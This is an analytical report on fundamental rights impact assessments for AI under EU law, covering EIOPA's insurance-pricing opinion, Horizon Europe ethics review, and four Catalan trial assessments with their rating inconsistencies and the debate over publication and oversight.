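EIOPA issued its opinion on 6 August 2025 to tell national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion excludes high-risk systems, so it covers car and home pricing but not life and health pricing.

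Insurers should first assess each system's impact, considering how many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones, how far it acts on its own, and whether the type of insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. Systems with greater impact need stricter safeguards. Customers who ask should receive a simple explanation of how the AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. Two years after publishing this guidance, EIOPA plans to examine how supervisors apply it.

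The opinion's annex gives examples of fairness measures and warns that some can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that people with the same risk pay the same price. In the example above, actuarial fairness would mean charging a minority customer in District A €1,500 and a neighbour €900. Equal average prices for the two groups would break that principle, because their expected costs differ.

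EIOPA lets insurers choose the measures that suit their business. This is a weakness, because an insurer that tests only whether its predictions match actual costs could pass while charging the minority far more. An assessor should ask for at least one measure that compares groups, and for an explanation of any gap.

### Three judgements that differ from lending

A hypothetical health insurer covers 200,000 people for medicines and specialist visits that the public system only partly covers. It now prices by age and wants AI to set individual premiums at each renewal. Its total income would stay the same. 150,000 people would save €120 a year, and 50,000 would pay €360 more on average. These 50,000 include 7,000 of the insurer's 10,000 chronically ill customers, whose premiums would rise by an average of €1,200.

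A lender has a record of everyone it refuses, but people who cannot afford an insurance premium simply don't renew. The team treats a premium as unaffordable if it takes more than 10% of a household's disposable income. This would be true for 6,000 of the 10,000 chronically ill customers, or 60%, so exposure is high. If 4,000 of those 6,000 then gave up their cover, a review of the remaining customers would find unaffordable premiums for 2,000 out of 6,000, or 33%, and exposure would appear to have fallen to medium. The team must therefore define the group before prices change and keep track of those who leave. It should also count children insured on a parent's policy.

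Gravity depends on what people lose if they cannot afford the premium. The team rates it high here because people without this health policy may delay treatment or go without medicines. It would be low if the policy covered only private hospital rooms. The European Commission treats private health insurance as an essential service even where everyone has public care, but that classification does not determine gravity, since losing a top-up policy may do little harm. In life insurance, gravity can depend on whether a mortgage requires the cover, because a family that cannot afford it may be unable to buy a home.

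The team also rates effort higher than in the lending example, at high instead of medium. An appeal can correct a false diagnosis but not a true one, and other insurers will ask about the same illness. Someone who drops their insurance and returns a year later may face a waiting period or a policy that excludes the illness. A refund cannot replace treatment the person missed. Together, high effort and high gravity give high severity.

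The insurer could cap the increase for the 7,000 customers at an average of €300. That would cost €6.3 million a year, or €42 for each of the 150,000 people whose premiums would fall, and they would still save €78 each.

### Is risk-based pricing fair?

Insurers argue that charging people according to their own risk is fair in itself. Insurance Europe, the industry federation, makes this case on its *Consumer regulation* page in response to plans for an EU Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. The federation wants any new rules to leave risk-based underwriting intact. It also defends scoring tools, arguing that they encourage customers to prevent risks.

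The economic argument is adverse selection. If everyone pays the same price, people who expect high costs buy cover and people who expect low costs don't. Suppose 8,000 customers cost the insurer €500 a year each and 2,000 cost €3,000 each. A single price of €1,000 covers the claims. If 6,000 of the low-cost customers leave, the average cost of the rest rises to €1,750, which may lead more low-cost customers to leave.

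Adverse selection is a serious problem for voluntary insurance, and a single insurer can hardly solve it alone, but it does not justify unlimited detail in pricing. It depends on customers knowing more about their risk than the insurer does. If AI finds a risk that customers do not know about, they cannot have chosen their cover because of it. The insurer may still want to use the information to keep rivals from attracting its lowest-risk customers, but a rule that binds every insurer removes most of that pressure, as the ban on sex-based pricing did. The Netherlands goes further by making basic health insurance compulsory, requiring the same premium for everyone on the same policy, and compensating insurers that have sicker customers.

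Cancer patients' organisations object instead that insurers penalise survivors for an old illness long after they have recovered. These organisations have won limits on the use of past diagnoses in several countries, and now in EU rules on loan-related insurance. BETTER FINANCE (2024), a federation of investors and users of financial services, warns that AI can perpetuate discrimination in insurance pricing. It calls for strong safeguards on risk-based pricing but not for an end to it.

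Insurers' own forecasts partly support these critics. In the 2023 survey, most respondents expected digitalisation to reduce financial inclusion moderately over the next three years. They also expected a moderate increase in unlawful discrimination or unfair treatment. But EIOPA (2025) noted reports that AI-based pricing sometimes reduces costs and makes people easier to insure.

The defence of risk-based pricing also fails where prices reflect something other than risk. Lehtmets reports that the Dutch financial supervisor found almost half of non-life insurers earned higher margins on loyal customers than on newer ones. Germany's supervisor found similar patterns. A health insurer could do the same by using AI to predict who is too ill or too busy to switch. An assessor should therefore ask for the expected cost behind each price and check whether margins are higher for customers who are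 less likely to leave.

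## How a finished assessment is checked

A team that has rated its own system and chosen its own safeguards can easily overlook problems with either. How much an outsider can do about this depends on why the team made the assessment. Ethics reviewers can block a research project's funding, whereas a bank covered by Article 27 of the AI Act only has to notify an authority of its results.

### The ethics review of a research proposal

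Applicants for Horizon Europe money first answer yes-or-no questions in ten categories, from human embryos to artificial intelligence. ESE's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*, a page for hormone researchers, reproduces the AI question. The question covers using AI as well as developing it, so even a team that uses bought speech-recognition software to transcribe interviews has to tick "yes". The team must then explain whether its use or development of AI could raise human rights concerns and what it will do about them.

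According to the University of Ljubljana, the form has two sections for such explanations, each limited to 5,000 characters. Each section holds roughly 800 words, which is enough to name the rights at stake but hardly enough to rate five of them with reasons, so a full FRIA would have to go into an annex.

The Commission then reviews the proposal with the help of independent ethics experts:

| Stage | When | Possible results |
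|---|---|---|
| Screening | During or shortly after the scientific evaluation | Clearance; clearance with conditions, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser; referral to a full assessment |
| Full assessment | Before the parties sign the grant agreement | Clearance; clearance with requirements in the grant agreement; a request for more information or a second assessment; refusal after a second assessment |
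| Checks, reviews and audits | While the project is running | A finding on whether the team is meeting its ethics requirements |

A project gets a full assessment if it raises serious or complex issues, such as the use of sensitive personal data, vulnerable participants or AI that works closely with people. If the reviewers refuse clearance, the EU cannot fund the project, however good the science is.

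Rijo reports that, under the research note's checklist, ethics panels should ask for a FRIA where a proposal lacks one. A panel could request the FRIA as additional information during the full assessment, so that the team has to produce it before getting any money. Or it could clear the proposal on condition that the team delivers a FRIA later, by which time the team may have hired its staff and chosen its model.

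The earlier date gives reviewers more influence, but an assessment of an unbuilt system relies on guesses about error rates. A panel could sensibly ask for a first version before the grant and new ratings once a working model exists. The procedure allows this, because grant holders must report substantial new ethics issues and the Commission can check on them during the project.

No such panel reviews a bank's system before the bank starts using it. A research team testing a loan model on 300 volunteers may therefore face a stricter check than a lender scoring 40,000 real applicants.

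### Four trials in Catalonia

The best evidence of how the method works in practice comes from Catalonia. On 28 January 2025, the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, presented the guide described earlier to the regional parliament, along with four assessments of real systems. Mantelero led the working group. The results below come from the Croatian edition of the guide, by Mantelero and colleagues.

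| System | Right | Before measures | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which students will drop out | Human dignity | Medium | Low |
| | Private and family life | Medium | Medium |
| | Data protection | Medium | Medium |
| | Non-discrimination | Medium | Medium |
| Matching employees to vacancies | Data protection | Low | No second rating |
| | Non-discrimination and gender equality | Low | No second rating |
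| | Workers' information and consultation | Low | No second rating |
| Predicting how cancer patients respond to treatment | Data protection | Medium | Medium |
| | Non-discrimination | Very high | Medium |
| | Physical and mental health | High or very high | Medium or high |
| Voice assistant for older people | Data protection | High | Medium |
| | Non-discrimination | High | Medium |
| | Health care | Medium | Medium |
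| | Social assistance | Medium | Medium |
| | Access to services of general economic interest | Medium | Medium |

The student system changed most visibly. It uses school records, enrolment data and university results to predict who is likely to drop out, and the original plan was to show each student's risk as green, yellow or red. During the assessment, the team decided that only tutors should see individual predictions. Teachers would see only totals for their classes, so that they would not unconsciously write off weak students. Students would no longer see their own colour, because it might cause them stress. The team also decided not to use health data on disabilities and special educational needs.

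These are improvements, but if the colour is hidden, students can't challenge a wrong prediction they don't know about. The team had noticed that the model had no information about events such as the death of a close relative, which a student would readily mention. It did not rate access to a remedy.

In the second case, a company used four machine-learning models to rank its employees, including those who had not applied, by their suitability for a vacancy. Human resources staff made the final choice. The company already had extensive controls, including 144 from a guide by the Spanish data protection agency, and the team counted them in its first rating, which came out low for all three rights. The only new measure was training to stop staff from relying too much on the ranking, and the design stayed the same. Without a rating that leaves out the existing controls, a reader cannot tell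 how much they achieved, though they may well have been good.

The cancer system was trained on medical images of 5,000 patients in ten European countries. Its developers then planned to test it in Asia, Africa and South America, where it might be less accurate because images can differ between ethnic groups. The team rated the risk of discrimination very high and proposed broadening the training data.

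For the right to health, the team rated four situations separately, depending on whether the patient was European and whether follow-up care could correct a mistake. This was a good decision because a single rating would have hidden which patients were in most danger. With the planned measures, the risk was medium for European patients when follow-up care could correct a mistake, and high in the other three situations. The case study does not record a decision on whether to use the system in the three high-risk situations, although Mantelero rejects usefulness as a reason to accept a high risk.

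The fourth system, ATENEA, is a voice-operated tablet for people over 65 who live alone. It can call relatives or an ambulance and book appointments with doctors and social services. To protect users' data, the team kept voice identification optional and ruled out profiling people by the services they use. The team also planned better technical support and information about other ways to reach a doctor.

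ATENEA may not understand people with speech difficulties or a poor command of Catalan and Spanish. The team proposed training it to cope with some of these situations and restricting who could use it. The restriction helped to lower exposure from medium to low, because fewer of the remaining users would have trouble being understood. But the people it excluded lost the whole service, which made the discrimination against them worse.

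### What the trials show

The trials show that people from universities, a bank and a city council could use the method, and that discussing rights could change a design. The student dashboards are good evidence of this, though the evidence would be stronger if the teams had worked without help from an expert in the method.

Mantelero and colleagues acknowledge that the four cases were the first ones the group discussed, and they do not present them as best practice. They left out other cases to protect confidentiality, including some in which the assessment affected the design. The published cases may therefore understate how often the method leads to changes.

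None of the four case studies reports an error rate or figures from a test. The second ratings are mostly predictions of what the measures would achieve. The university team found making these predictions one of the hardest parts of the work, because it had to imagine how changes that nobody had yet made would affect each right.

The ratings are also inconsistent. All four teams were supposed to use the same matrices, but identical ratings led to different levels:

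| Combination | Result in some cases | Result in another case |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability and very high exposure | Medium likelihood (vacancies, cancer) | Low likelihood (voice assistant) |
| Low likelihood and medium severity | Low (vacancies) | Medium (voice assistant) |
| Medium likelihood and low severity | Low (students, vacancies) | Medium (cancer) |
| High likelihood and medium severity | Medium (students) | High (voice assistant) |

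The translation may have introduced some of these differences. If it did not, the teams or their reviewers read the coloured tables differently, and nobody corrected the results before publication. The last row matters most, because data protection for the students would have been rated high instead of medium under the rule used for the voice assistant.

The ATENEA team rated high gravity combined with low effort as medium severity. If the region in the family-aid example did the same, easier appeals would no longer bring its final level down to low.

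Other organisations have adopted the model anyway. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) names the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities as adopters. The law requires an assessment but gives little guidance on how to make one, so it is unsurprising that organisations want a ready-made method. Their adoption of the model shows this demand, but is not evidence that its ratings are accurate.

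### The program and the combined form

Software could prevent some of these inconsistencies. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program that the authority released on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, gives the four ratings for each right and enters the measures. The program then recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. It runs on the user's computer in Catalan, Spanish or English. APDCAT states that it makes no remote connections, which should reassure a company with confidential plans.

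A program that always applies the same matrices will give the same level for the same ratings. But it cannot check whether the ratings are right, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. A neatly formatted report may make weak reasoning harder to notice.

The authority's network of data protection officers, DPD en xarxa, also offers the 64-page combined form for a DPIA and a FRIA mentioned earlier. Both assessments use the same opening description of the project, its data and its AI, so the team writes it only once. The data protection assessment then takes up 40 pages and the fundamental rights assessment five. These page counts exaggerate the difference, because the team fills in the same short tables again for each right. Still, compliance officers may be tired by page 60 and feel that the work is nearly done.

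### Signs of a poor assessment

A reviewer can spot many weak assessments without knowing much about the technology:

| Failure | Sign | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| It names rights only in general terms | The entry mentions no person, event or consequence | Who could suffer what, and how? |
| The measures have no link to a risk | The same list appears under several rights | Which rating does each measure change, and how do you know? |
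| The team measured exposure against the wrong group | The percentage refers to all users or the whole public, or it falls because people have left | What share of the people whose right is at stake could the fault affect? |
| The ratings bunch in the middle | Nearly every level is medium, for similar reasons | What evidence would have made this rating low or high? |
| Data protection stands in for every right | The entry on discrimination discusses consent and deletion dates | Would your answer change if the system used no personal data? |
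| The team has not updated it | The assessment is older than the current model or use | What has changed since this date? |

The Catalan cases contain several of these signs. The ATENEA team described the danger to health care and to social assistance in the same general words, as poor functioning that might weaken the guarantee of the right. A more concrete entry might describe a woman with slurred speech after a stroke who asks the tablet for an ambulance and is not understood. Such an entry would also have raised doubts about the ratings, because the team thought speech problems were likely to exclude people but rated the probability of harm to health low.

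The same team listed technical documentation, risk management and human oversight as measures for both data protection and non-discrimination. The AI Act already requires these of high-risk systems. They may be useful, but none of them shows how the tablet will understand someone with a stammer.

Reasons given for one right can also end up under another. After its measures, the ATENEA team wrote that gravity had fallen from very high to high for both health care and social assistance, but its first table had already rated both high. For social assistance, it also recorded a fall in effort from medium to low, though effort was already low. A reviewer can find such mistakes in a few minutes by comparing the two tables line by line.

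In the student case, the team measured exposure in two different ways, although the fault was partly the same. The model leaves out factors that matter for small groups, such as students who need adapted teaching. The team rated exposure low under human dignity because few students belong to these groups, but very high under non-discrimination because the algorithm applies to everyone. The useful measure is how many of the students in those groups could receive a misleading prediction, and neither rating provides it.

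The cancer team mistakenly rated the effort needed to overcome discrimination by how hard it would be to adapt or retrain the algorithm. The scale measures how hard it is for the people affected to overcome the harm, and a better model does not help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment. This mistake affected the result, because the fall from very high to medium is partly due to a low effort rating, which is meant for harm that people can overcome without any problem.

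It is easy to count how many ratings bunch at the same level. After the measures, three of the teams rated a total of twelve rights again, and ten ended at medium. Some of these ratings may be right, but seven of the twelve were the same as before the measures. A reader learns little from a table where nearly every rating is medium and most have not changed.

The published cases are first assessments, so they cannot show whether the teams keep their assessments up to date. ATENEA will test this, because its developers want to add shopping and banking, which would put users at risk of losing money. An assessment that still covered only phone calls and appointments would then be out of date.

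### The dispute over box-ticking and burden

ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions, asks the Commission to require expertise in fundamental rights from whoever carries out an assessment. It fears that organisations will leave the job to their data protection officers to save time. The Catalan trials give some support to this fear, because a data protection officer usually did the first analysis. The cancer team pointed out that such officers do not necessarily know enough about other rights to identify which ones are at stake.

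ENNHRI's second demand is that deployers publish their findings in open registers, because people cannot challenge a harm they know nothing about. It would allow only narrow exceptions for trade secrets and national security, and deployers would still have to publish as full a version as possible. Annex VIII of the AI Act already requires public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but banks and insurers have no such duty.

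The Catalan teams' answers suggest that deployers would publish little voluntarily. One question on the form is whether the organisation has publicly reported the system's possible impact on rights. The university team recommended publishing a summary, and the company had informed its staff and their representatives. The cancer team answered no, and the ATENEA team answered no because the law did not require it.

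As an example of what secrecy can hide, CECU cites RisCanvi, a system Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Its estimates can influence decisions on leave and parole, but for years the authorities did not tell prisoners about the system. Outside researchers later found that it tended to overestimate the risk, and journalists uncovered many of the details. An internal assessment might have found the same fault, but prisoners could not have used the finding to contest a decision unless they had seen it.

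The Spanish federation also wants people to be able to challenge the assessment itself and hold a deployer to the measures it promised. It asks for authorities that look at assessments before harm occurs. This would close the main gap in Article 27, but someone would have to read hundreds of assessments early enough to prevent harm.

CECU also warns against a "tick box culture" and wants the details of each case to shape the discussion, with a closed questionnaire as only part of it. The deployer would have to respond to objections, explain its decisions and remain willing to stop. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights share this concern. Their guide, written mainly for public bodies, divides the work into five phases. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* also presents it as a benchmark for civil society groups that want to judge an assessment.

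An assessment can stop a project, which is one sign that it is more than a formality. ENNHRI cites a case from Rotterdam, where an assessment done with the Dutch form concluded that the city should not use a system for detecting fraud. The assessors doubted that the system could be transparent and lawful enough. This single case does not show how often assessments end this way.

Deployers have reason to worry about the cost, since only one of the Dutch organisations described earlier could afford to hire a human rights specialist. The Commission has tried to keep the work manageable with a standard template, an automated tool and permission to reuse parts of a DPIA. These choices are reasonable for a small lender, whose compliance officer may have to choose between writing more documentation and testing the model.

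The Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) argues from the Catalan trials that a well-designed assessment takes "limited effort" and does not burden organisations excessively. This applies to a first round by people with the right background. Three three-hour meetings of six people would take 54 person-hours, plus preparation and the final review. That is little work for a large bank but a serious commitment for a lender with ten employees.

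Both sides want to avoid long checklists, but for different reasons. The Turin group thinks they waste time, while the participants in the student case thought they do not allow a thorough analysis of rights. A short form with open questions would suit both. It would also require more judgement from the person filling it in, so the money saved on paperwork might have to be spent on expertise.

The main disagreement is about outside scrutiny. Publishing an existing assessment takes little work beyond removing confidential details, so burden is a weak argument against publication. It is a much stronger argument against reviewing every assessment before the system is used. An authority with few staff could instead start with the systems that still pose a high risk to at least one right after all measures have been taken. Of the four Catalan cases, only the cancer system would qualify. But this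 rule would give deployers a reason to rate the risk "medium", so the authority would also have to check some of the other assessments at random.
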